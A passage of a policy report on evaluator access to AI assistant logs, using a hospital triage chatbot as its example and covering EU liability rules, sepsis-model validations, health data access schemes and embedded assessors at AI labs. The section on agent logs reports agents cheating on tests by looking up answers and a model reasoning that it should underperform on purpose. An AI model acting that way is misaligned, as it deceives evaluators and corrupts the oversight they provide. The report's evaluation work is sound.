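At the first stage, outside testing done without any logs could help someone obtain them. The man's hospital record shows that he waited an hour and then needed intensive care. His claim would look much more plausible if independent testers had also found that the assistant often underrates asthma, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found with ChatGPT Health.

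The presumption in Article 10 covers only the defect. If the vendor refused to hand over the conversation, the court would presume that the assistant was defective, but the man would still have to show that faster treatment would have kept him out of intensive care. Article 10 would make that easier to prove only if his injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.

The words "at its disposal" create the same difficulty as "under their control" in the AI Act. A vendor that deleted the conversation months ago, or never stored it, arguably hasn't failed to disclose it. The directive itself doesn't require anyone to keep logs.

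Two other rules in Article 10 reduce this advantage. One requires a court to presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, the vendor of a triage assistant that can't record events would therefore start the case at a disadvantage. It's less clear that the presumption applies if the assistant made a log and the vendor deleted it too early, because that is a failure by the vendor rather than a fault in the product.

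The other rule is for cases that are too technical to prove. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving it. The preamble suggests that a claimant shouldn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The rule could therefore help a claimant if the model provider had kept the hidden reasoning but nobody could interpret it.

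The man could sue the model provider as well as the vendor. The directive covers the makers of components, including digital services that a product needs to work, if the component was defective and made the product defective. If he sued both, the court could order the model provider to disclose its records, including classifier results and routing that the vendor never had. He would first need a plausible case that the model was at fault, and those records may be the only way to find out whether it was. The hospital didn't make the assistant, so he would normally have to sue it under national negligence law, which would also determine what it had to disclose.

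A claimant has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A vendor could therefore lawfully delete a conversation after six months and receive the claim two and a half years later. Having nothing to disclose might benefit the vendor, but if the court presumed a defect on one of the other grounds, the vendor would have lost the best evidence that its assistant had given the right advice.

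## Setting up protected access: what health data shows

Lawsuits open records only after something has gone wrong, and then mostly to the lawyers and experts in the case. Evaluators who want to find faults before anyone sues need a more routine way to get access. Health care has the longest experience with this, because researchers have long needed records that patients have reason to keep private.

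### How hospitals tested Epic's sepsis alert

Epic makes the software many hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic had tested the model at three sites and reported good accuracy. The hospitals that bought it could check that claim because they held both the scores and the records of what happened to the patients.

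In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan with medical records showing who had developed sepsis and when. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

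Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model's sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about seven in eight were false.

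Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they start using the model. This only partly answers the study, because choosing a better threshold changes how many cases the model catches and how many false alarms it raises, but not the AUC, which covers every threshold. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could change the AUC.

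Epic and the University of Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The Michigan team used clinical signs. Measuring how much that choice mattered required patient records.

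Later studies of the model's first version mostly supported Michigan's findings. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC close to Michigan's. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at four American health systems, running the first silently alongside it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

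| Model and test | Hospital stays or cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own tests | Three sites | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Version 1, Michigan | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Version 1, three outside studies combined | 922,754 | 0.65 |
| Version 1, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Version 2, Epic's own tests | Three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Version 2, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

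Outside testing confirmed Epic's figures for the second version, which gives some support to its point about tuning. The new model still raises many false alarms: when Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss far more patients than expected.

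The method transfers well to AI logs. The researchers didn't need access to Epic's training data or an explanation of why the model gave a particular score. The hospital group could repeat the Michigan study on its triage assistant using the urgency rating, the version name and the patient's outcome. It would need the conversation only to find out why the assistant had failed. Several hospitals can also cooperate without pooling patient data. In the 2026 study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own records, and they combined only the results.

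There are two reasons not to rely on this model alone. First, hospitals had used version 1 for about three years before the Michigan results came out, because nothing required them to test it. Second, evidence doesn't always lead hospitals to act. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

### Gag clauses and information blocking in the United States

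A hospital that finds a fault in its health records software also has to be free to talk about it. American vendors' contracts once contained gag clauses, which restricted what customers could say about the software. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, warned that such terms discouraged users from sharing information about risks to patients.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 addressed the problem through certification, a voluntary federal approval. Most record vendors seek it because hospitals can lose Medicare money if they use uncertified software. A 2020 rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, put the ban into effect. ONC (2022) explains that the rule covers communication in any form, including screenshots and video.

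The current text, in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, protects what customers say about six subjects, including the software's usability, its security and users' experiences with it. Vendors can't enforce a clause in an old contract that breaks the rule. They must remove the clause when they next renew or change the contract, and until then they must tell the customer every year that they won't enforce it. ModMed, a record vendor, makes this promise in its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*.

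If a customer reports a hazard to a government agency, an accreditation organisation or a patient safety organisation, the vendor can't restrict the report at all, even if it contains trade secrets. For other communications, such as a journal article, the vendor may forbid customers from disclosing aspects of the software that users don't see, and may limit screenshots to the number needed to make the point.

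If this rule covered an American hospital's triage assistant, the hospital could publish a screenshot of the assistant telling a man with asthma to wait. The vendor could stop the hospital from publishing the system prompt, because users don't see it, but not from sending the prompt to a patient safety organisation as part of a hazard report. This division is sensible, and a European hospital could copy it into its contract. It also gives customers more freedom than the benchmarking restrictions in many AI providers' terms.

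But the rule protects speech and doesn't give anyone data. The Cures Act separately prohibits information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with lawful access to electronic health information, or with its exchange or use. ONC's *Enforcement Alert* puts the maximum penalty for software developers at $1 million per violation, and they can also lose their certification. *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that doctors can instead lose some Medicare pay, and that ONC publishes their names.

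Enforcement has been slow. ONC has received 2,450 possible claims since the rules took effect in April 2021, according to Reynolds, though nobody has established how many were justified. In February 2026 ONC began sending letters of nonconformity to some record vendors. These are formal warnings under the certification programme, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that they aren't fines. Healthcare Dive described such notices as potentially the first enforcement since Congress banned the practice almost ten years earlier.

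In October 2026 ONC finished a deregulatory rule that removes 14 of its 60 certification criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC postponed a decision on its proposal to narrow the exceptions to the ban on information blocking. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors and had criticised the proposal, welcomed the delay. The ban on gag clauses seems to be unchanged, since it isn't among the conditions changed in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

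The same rule ends a requirement that would have helped evaluators. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that makers of certified record software will no longer have to give users "model cards", which describe how their AI tools were developed and tested. After the rule takes effect at the end of December, a hospital will have less information to compare its own results with.

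For AI logs, the biggest limit is who these laws cover. A vendor of certified health record software is subject to the bans on gag clauses and information blocking. A company that sells only a triage chatbot may never seek certification, and its model provider has even less reason to. A conversation with the chatbot is probably health information if staff use it to decide on treatment, but the model's hidden reasoning probably isn't.

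### An application under the European Health Data Space

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, which will let outsiders apply for permits to study health data held by hospitals, companies and others. Each EU country must set up a health data access body, a public authority that decides on the applications in place of the organisation holding the data. A hospital therefore can't refuse a study because it expects an embarrassing result.

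One permitted purpose is health research that tests and evaluates algorithms, including AI systems. An evaluator who wanted to know how often the triage assistant underrates asthma would therefore have a good basis for applying, and would go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | The hospital describes its datasets publicly and checks the description each year | Continuous |
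| Application | The evaluator states the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards | None set |
| Permit | The access body approves or refuses | 3 months, or 6 for a complex case |
| Delivery | The hospital sends the data to the access body | 3 months, or 6 if justified |
| Preparation | The access body makes the data available to the evaluator | Normally 2 months |
| Analysis | The evaluator works in a secure processing environment | Up to 10 years, renewable once |
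| Publication | The evaluator publishes the results, without personal data | 18 months after finishing |

A secure processing environment is a controlled computer system for analysing sensitive data. Under Article 73, only the people named in the permit may use it, and the system must log what they do. They can take out statistics but not patients' records. The evaluator normally gets anonymous data. If the analysis needs to follow individual patients, the access body can replace patients' names with codes, provided the evaluator explains why anonymous data is not enough.

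An evaluator who needs only a few figures can make a simpler data request and receive anonymous statistics instead of access. The statistics would show, for example, how many patients went to intensive care after the assistant told them to wait, but the evaluator wouldn't be able to read any conversations.

The access body may charge fees in proportion to the work, and these can include the hospital's costs of preparing the data. Countries may charge university researchers and public bodies less. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason and can later opt back in, but opting out doesn't affect existing permits. Countries may allow exceptions to the opt-out for some public-interest work. If many patients who distrust AI opted out, the remaining conversations would be a biased sample, and the evaluator might be unable to tell how biased.

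A hospital that fails to provide data can face daily penalties, as well as fines of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% for an evaluator who tries to identify patients or takes personal data out of the environment.

None of this is available yet. The regulation came into force in March 2025. According to Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*, the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the main technical rules, and access starts in March 2029 for most kinds of data and in March 2031 for some, such as genomic data. SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health service's digital agency, also tells hospitals and researchers to expect applications to start in 2029.

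### Whether the regulation covers a chatbot's logs

The regulation's list of health data types doesn't include chatbot conversations by name, but they could qualify in several ways, depending on what the chatbot is for and where the conversations end up.

The simplest case is a conversation that the hospital files in the patient's electronic record, because the regulation covers those records. If the assistant is a medical device, the regulation's list also includes data the device generates automatically and other health data from it. The urgency rating clearly counts as automatically generated data. The patient's typed message may not, but it probably counts as other health data.

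A consumer product like ChatGPT Health might count as a wellness application, which is software people use to learn about their own health outside medical care. The regulation also covers data from these applications, but lets countries add stricter safeguards. A general chatbot probably doesn't count, even when somebody asks it about a wheeze, because its maker didn't intend it for health.

The duty to supply personal data falls on an organisation that decides how to use them, which in the triage example is normally the hospital. A vendor that only handles messages on the hospital's instructions would not usually have to supply its own copy. The model provider is even less likely to have to, because it sells a general model and has no health product. An evaluator with a permit could therefore get the conversation and the patient's outcome from the hospital, but not the hidden reasoning,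 the classifier results or the routing.

The vendor could object that its trade secrets appear in some of the hospital's data. The access body can then impose protective measures, and must refuse access if these can't prevent a serious risk to the secrets. The evaluator might therefore not get to see the system prompt, but trade secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold what the assistant told patients.

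The regulation gives access only to records that already exist. It doesn't require the hospital to obtain the vendor's log or to record when a nurse overrides the assistant. A hospital that receives no conversations from its vendor has none to list in the catalogue.

### OpenSAFELY and running the analyst's code on the records

OpenSAFELY, a system for studying family doctors' patient records in England, gives researchers even less contact with the data. They send code to where the records are already stored and never see an individual patient's record, whereas most researchers who study patient records get a copy or permission to view them. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY with several partners in 2020, when the government urgently needed to know who was most at risk from Covid.

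A study goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to NHS England, which runs the health service and decides which projects to approve.
2. The researcher writes the analysis code and tests it on dummy data, which the software generates at random to match the structure of the real records.
3. The researcher publishes the code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and submits it as a job.
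4. OpenSAFELY runs the job inside the secure environment. A public web page shows who requested it, what it did and when.
5. The researcher views the resulting tables and graphs in a tool called Airlock.
6. Checkers make sure that the results can't identify anyone before they release them.

In OpenSAFELY, the records of more than 58 million patients stay inside the data centres of the companies that supply doctors' record software, according to the Bennett Institute. The institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the system had supported 181 projects from 30 organisations and produced over a hundred completed outputs.

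OpenSAFELY's first paper appeared in *Nature*. The Bennett Institute's *What is OpenSAFELY* (2020) calls it the world's largest analysis of Covid risk factors. The paper covered about 17 million adults and found that Black and South Asian people died of Covid at a nearly 50% higher rate than white people of similar age, health and income. A single clinic's records would include too few deaths to show this difference.

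The researchers produced their first analyses within five weeks, partly because of their method and partly because a government direction in 2020 permitted research on Covid. OpenSAFELY could not study every healthcare topic until a second direction in 2025. An AI company or hospital group could install similar software quickly and still wait years for the legal authority to use it.

In *This open source project is using Python, SQL and Docker*, Ben Goldacre, who leads the project, describes it as a move from trusting approved researchers to proving what they did. Publishing every job also makes it harder to run ten analyses and report only the most convenient one, and it makes disagreements easier to settle. If the Michigan researchers' code could have run on Epic's own test data, Epic could have changed the definition of sepsis, rerun the code and shown everyone the difference.

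Openness lets the company under assessment see what the researchers are looking for. This matters much less for a study of past conversations than for the Commission's tests of a live model, because the company can't secretly alter its past answers if somebody else holds a copy or the hashes.

### A protected log for the triage assistant

The hospital group could combine these precedents without waiting for 2029. It would keep each conversation, urgency rating, version name, staff action and patient outcome in its own secure processing environment, and let outside evaluators run code there. Its contract with the vendor would copy the American rule on gag clauses, so that staff could report a hazard with all the evidence and evaluators could publish what they found.

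The hospital group shouldn't decide alone which studies to allow, because it chose the assistant and may want to defend it. A panel with outside clinicians and patients could decide instead, and publish each application with the reasons for its decision. The vendor could ask the panel to keep its system prompt confidential but would have no vote.

A sensible first study would copy the Michigan one and calculate a miss rate for each version:

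miss rate for version *v* = emergencies that *v* rated as non-urgent ÷ all emergencies that *v* assessed

In Michigan the equivalent figure was 1,709 of 2,552, or 67%. The difficult part is deciding who counts as an emergency. If the assistant correctly sends a patient to a doctor and the doctor prevents an asthma attack from getting worse, the record shows that the patient went home well, and the assistant's rating may look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues faced a related problem, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. For triage, clinicians could read a random sample of cases with the assistant's rating hidden and judge how urgent each patient's condition was on arrival.

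One hospital group may see too few severe asthma cases for a reliable answer. The vendor's other customers could run the same published code on their own logs and send only the totals, much as the four American health systems did. The evaluators could then also see whether the assistant fails everywhere or only at some sites, such as those where many patients write in a second language.

### Recordings that note-taking tools delete

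Medical records preserve some kinds of evidence much better than others. Many doctors now use ambient scribes, AI tools that record a consultation and draft the note. The doctor corrects the draft and files it. The vendor or hospital often deletes the recording soon afterwards to protect the patient's privacy, but the final note may remain for decades.

This defeats the method that worked for the sepsis alert. An evaluator with every note in the hospital can't tell that a scribe left out a patient's chest pain, because the note seems complete without it. If the patient later has a heart attack, it will look from the record as if the patient never mentioned pain. Even comparing the note with the AI's first draft would show only what the doctor changed, and a doctor who forgot the remark would not have added it.

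Keeping every recording would be excessive and might make patients speak less freely. A random sample would be enough to measure how often the tool omits something important. If clinicians compared 1,000 recordings with the corresponding notes and found 20 serious omissions, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 3%. The hospital could ask the sampled patients for consent, keep their recordings in the secure environment until the clinicians had listened to them, and then delete them. It would have to choose the sample before any recordings were deleted, and it couldn't leave the choice to the doctors, who might pick consultations that went smoothly.

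The triage assistant has the same weakness if it accepts speech. The log may contain a transcript in which the man says he used his inhaler "for times", and without the audio nobody can tell whether he said "four" or the software mistranscribed something else.

### Delay, cost and re-identification

Protected access can be too slow for evaluating AI systems. Suppose an evaluator applies under the European Health Data Space on 1 June 2029 for conversations from that April. Under the normal deadlines, the permit could come on 1 September, the hospital could deliver the data by 1 December, and the evaluator could start on 1 February 2030, eight months after applying. With the two extensions, it would take 14 months, and by then the vendor might have replaced the model more than once.

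The hospital could also delete the April conversations in October, before the access body's deadline for delivery, if it keeps its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum. The regulation doesn't expressly require the hospital to stop deleting logs while an application is pending.

Repeated studies reduce the first problem. A permit can last ten years, and the Bennett Institute notes that an OpenSAFELY analysis can rerun at regular intervals once it is set up. An evaluator could therefore apply once and measure the assistant's miss rate every month, including the first month of each new version. The hospital needs to fix retention separately, in its own policy.

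The cost is harder to judge in advance. OpenSAFELY could spread its costs over 181 projects, whereas a hospital group that built a secure environment for one assistant would pay the full cost itself, including the staff who check results. That favours regional or national environments that hold logs from many hospitals and several AI products, although these would also be more attractive targets for hackers.

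The most serious objection to opening chat logs is that people could be re-identified, since the details they give about their lives can identify them even without a name. Goldacre said it would have been "unimaginably dangerous" to analyse the health records of 40% of the population by sending out large extracts, and those records contained far less of people's own writing than chat logs do.

A secure environment handles this risk better than heavy redaction, which spoiled OpenAI's first sample for the newspapers. If evaluators can't take the text away, it needs less redaction, so they can still see, for example, that a patient was 36 and had used his inhaler four times.

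The checks on results can also hide dangerous failures, which are usually rare. These environments often suppress small numbers, since a table showing two patients with a rare disease in one town may reveal who they are. A rule that suppressed any count below eight would hide seven missed emergencies at a single hospital, so the checkers may need to combine several hospitals or months before they release the figure.

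### Conversations are harder to analyse than coded records

OpenSAFELY uses coded entries, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a blood pressure, and leaves out doctors' free text. A researcher who has never seen the real records can write a program that counts patients with a particular diagnosis, but no similar code exists for an AI assistant's failure to notice that a patient was getting worse.

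The difference in standardisation is slightly smaller than it sounds. The sepsis studies used some of the most standardised data in medicine, yet the researchers disagreed with Epic about who had sepsis. A single triage assistant also produces logs in one format at every hospital that uses it, while the formats of many record systems vary between hospitals. The OpenSAFELY method should work with few changes for the urgency ratings and outcomes.

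For the conversations themselves, an evaluator would probably use another AI model inside the environment to flag dangerous advice, and would have to measure that model's mistakes. In the earlier example, 520 of 200,000 triage conversations contained dangerous advice. Suppose the second model caught 90% of those, or 468, and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, or about 1,995. Only 19% of its flags would be correct. Clinicians would have to read all 2,463 flagged conversations, which would take about 205 hours at five minutes each. They would also have to read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many dangerous conversations the model had missed.

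An evaluation of chat logs can't keep people away from the records as completely as OpenSAFELY does, because somebody has to read what patients wrote. The readers could be clinicians who work under a duty of confidentiality and see only the conversations they have to judge. The outside evaluators would write the instructions and receive the totals. But if the hospital supplied all the readers, its own staff would be deciding which of its patients had received dangerous advice, so at least some readers should come from elsewhere.

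## Getting access as an outside researcher or auditor

A university researcher who wants to know whether the triage assistant is safe may have no contract with the hospital, no lawsuit and no official powers. Until applications under the European Health Data Space open in 2029, that researcher depends mostly on what companies publish or agree to share. The table lists the main routes, starting with those that give the least access.

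| Route | Who grants access | What it shows | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The provider, to anyone who accepts its terms | Answers to the researcher's own questions | The researcher, within those terms |
| Published or donated conversations | The users who took part | Real messages from an unrepresentative group | The researcher |
| Provider's study of usage | Nobody outside, as a rule | Totals from real conversations | The provider |
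| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | A national regulator | Data about certain risks on very large platforms and search engines | The researcher, who has to publish |
| Embedded assessment | The provider, by contract | Unreleased models, test transcripts and staff | The assessor, after the provider's redactions |

Technical papers usually measure depth differently, by how far an evaluator can see into the model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) rank access this way. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities of different words, and white-box access adds all of them. White-box access to the triage assistant's model would let an evaluator inspect every calculation, but it wouldn't show what patients type into the assistant.

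### Testing through the API, and terms that forbid it

Black-box access is enough to answer some questions. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of checking whether an application discriminates unlawfully. But the researcher first has to accept the provider's terms, which can restrict the test or what the researcher can do with the results.

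Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing benchmarks. Lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose database tests annoyed Oracle in the 1980s. AWS's general service terms have had a milder version, which lets customers publish a benchmark if they disclose everything needed to repeat it and let AWS test the customers' own products in return. Those terms are reasonable for a speed test, but if a safety evaluator had to disclose every prompt, the provider could train on them.

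AI companies more often ban using their services to build competing products or train competing models. Such a ban can apply to an evaluator who trains a small grading model on answers from one company's model, or who works for a firm that also sells AI.

In most known cases of enforcement, the company closed accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Independent researchers have had less bargaining power. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its software could reproduce frames from well-known films. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political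 advertising with data that volunteers had donated.

In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The group thought both promises were necessary because a researcher whose account is suspended can't finish the study, even if nobody sues. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours if auditors follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability for harm.

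Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access. NTIA lists the need to protect trade secrets, safeguards against misuse, and the privacy of people whose data an evaluation might reveal. Providers also can't tell from a series of questions about nerve agents whether the sender is a researcher or a poisoner. NTIA concludes that researchers should be vetted before they get sensitive access. But a provider that does the vetting can choose its own critics, so Longpre's group suggested letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers instead.

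### Conversations that users have given away

WildChat, the best-known published dataset, contains about a million conversations in its main 2024 release. It offered the public free access to ChatGPT's models through a website, and in return users agreed to let researchers collect and publish their chats. The site called the models through the API, so it could also record which model answered. Another dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations with 25 models, mostly from a site where visitors compare chatbots.

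Anyone can study these sets and publish the results without asking the model provider. The conversations show how people write when they aren't composing test questions, with typing errors, missing details and changes of subject. But people who look for a free chatbot on a developers' website aren't typical, and somebody having an asthma attack is unlikely to be among them. The conversations were also with models that the providers have since replaced.

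A researcher can instead ask volunteers to export and share their ChatGPT histories. This is one of the few ways for an outsider to connect a conversation with what happened next, because the researcher can interview the volunteer. The shared histories are poor evidence of how often something happens, since people with a bad experience are more likely to volunteer. Patients who used the triage assistant would first have to get their messages from the hospital.

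### What OpenAI can measure and outsiders can't

Providers can draw a sample from everything their users write. In 2025 OpenAI staff and outside economists published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which covered about 1.1 million conversations. Software sorted the messages by topic, and the researchers did not read them. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7% of messages, or roughly a billion of the 18 billion or so that users were then sending each week.

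The team tested its sorting software on WildChat, where people could read the messages and check the labels. An outsider could repeat that check but could not reproduce the 5.7% figure, which depends on conversations that only OpenAI holds. The sample also left out people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. They may discuss health more or less than others do, and an outsider can't find out.

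OpenAI has more recently described Deployment Simulation, a method that aims to forecast how a model will behave in use. It works best with representative data from real use, which OpenAI acknowledges that external evaluators often can't get. When OpenAI instead used WildChat, a public dataset of chats, the forecasts were less precise but still useful. Outsiders could therefore use public chats to find out which problems deserve attention. But they know how much precision this loses only because OpenAI had both sets of data and chose to compare them.

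### Whether the Digital Services Act reaches chatbots

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to obtain data that platforms would prefer not to share. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. Researchers apply to the national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a systemic risk, which can include a risk to public health. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The researchers must publish their results free of charge, and the platform cannot veto publication.

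The platform can object within 15 days that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. It then has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

Most chatbot conversations fall outside these rules because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public, and a chat with an assistant is private. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold. If that function were designated, researchers would have a good claim to data about searches, but a weaker one to conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search.

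The position is clearer for a chatbot inside a designated platform. Grok's public replies on X are ordinary posts, and Article 40 separately entitles qualifying researchers to data that a platform has already made public. X's terms nevertheless banned them from collecting such data automatically. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers in this way, so contract terms can't always keep researchers out in Europe. This doesn't help researchers who want to study the triage assistant, because a hospital's software is neither a platform nor a search engine.

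### What logs add to a test score

Evaluators also need the logs of their own tests. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a database, but most agent benchmarks record only whether the final result was right. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of the steps leading to that result.

Their main case was τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers while following a written policy. The usual measure, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times in a row. For each task it is calculated as follows, and the results are averaged:

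pass^5 = ways to choose 5 of the successful attempts ÷ ways to choose 5 of all attempts

An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts scores 126 ÷ 252, or 50%, so agents that succeed most of the time can still score low on this measure.

Thirteen models averaged 20.8% on the 50 tasks. The researchers searched the logs for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and especially those where better agents did worse. They used AI models to judge whether an answer marked wrong should have counted as right, then checked each task by hand. They found that 25 tasks were flawed. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average rose to 40.0%.

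Those two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so those tasks were close to impossible. But the search started from suspicious failures, so it was probably better at finding agents marked down unfairly than agents that passed when they shouldn't have.

The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

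Kirgis and colleagues collected other cases from published evaluations. Agents found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, or read the corrected code in a project's history instead of fixing the bug themselves. A scoring error made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was. OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well. A triage assistant could similarly pass a test by looking up the answer, if the test case and its correct urgency level were already in the library of past cases it consults. An evaluator could discover this only by reading the log.

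The AI models reading these logs can make mistakes too, but the researchers argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They recommend checking a sample of the labels against human judgment. A bigger limitation for the hospital is that the customers in all the airline conversations were simulated. The logs show why an agent failed the test, but not how often real customers would press it for a refund.

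Kirgis and colleagues want companies to release the logs of their internal evaluations, with controlled access where privacy or trade secrets require it. Until then, outsiders generally need a company's invitation to read them.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before late 2026, invited evaluators usually worked from outside the company, on its terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that testers signed non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. OpenAI's sample contract treated even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay testers regardless of their findings, and gave some testers zero data retention or access to models with fewer safeguards.

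METR's access increased over time. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also approved which confidential information METR could publish.

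An episode from the autumn shows what readers miss when they see only the public version of a report. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but someone with access to the private figures had to point out how close the estimate was to two.

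Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for going further. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that testing the finished model is too late because a model can do damage inside the company months before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by questioning the model.

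In September 2026 both companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Six METR staff now have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, an idea one respondent had already suggested to NTIA. Unlike those examiners, though, METR has access through an agreement rather than by law.

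Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, whose access and publication rights are narrower. Anthropic says it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it examines | Publication |
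|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is also planned | Own findings |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation | One report, covering released models only |
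| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Security researchers have long accepted short delays for the same reason, but a delay without a fixed limit could leave customers using a model that its provider knows is faulty.

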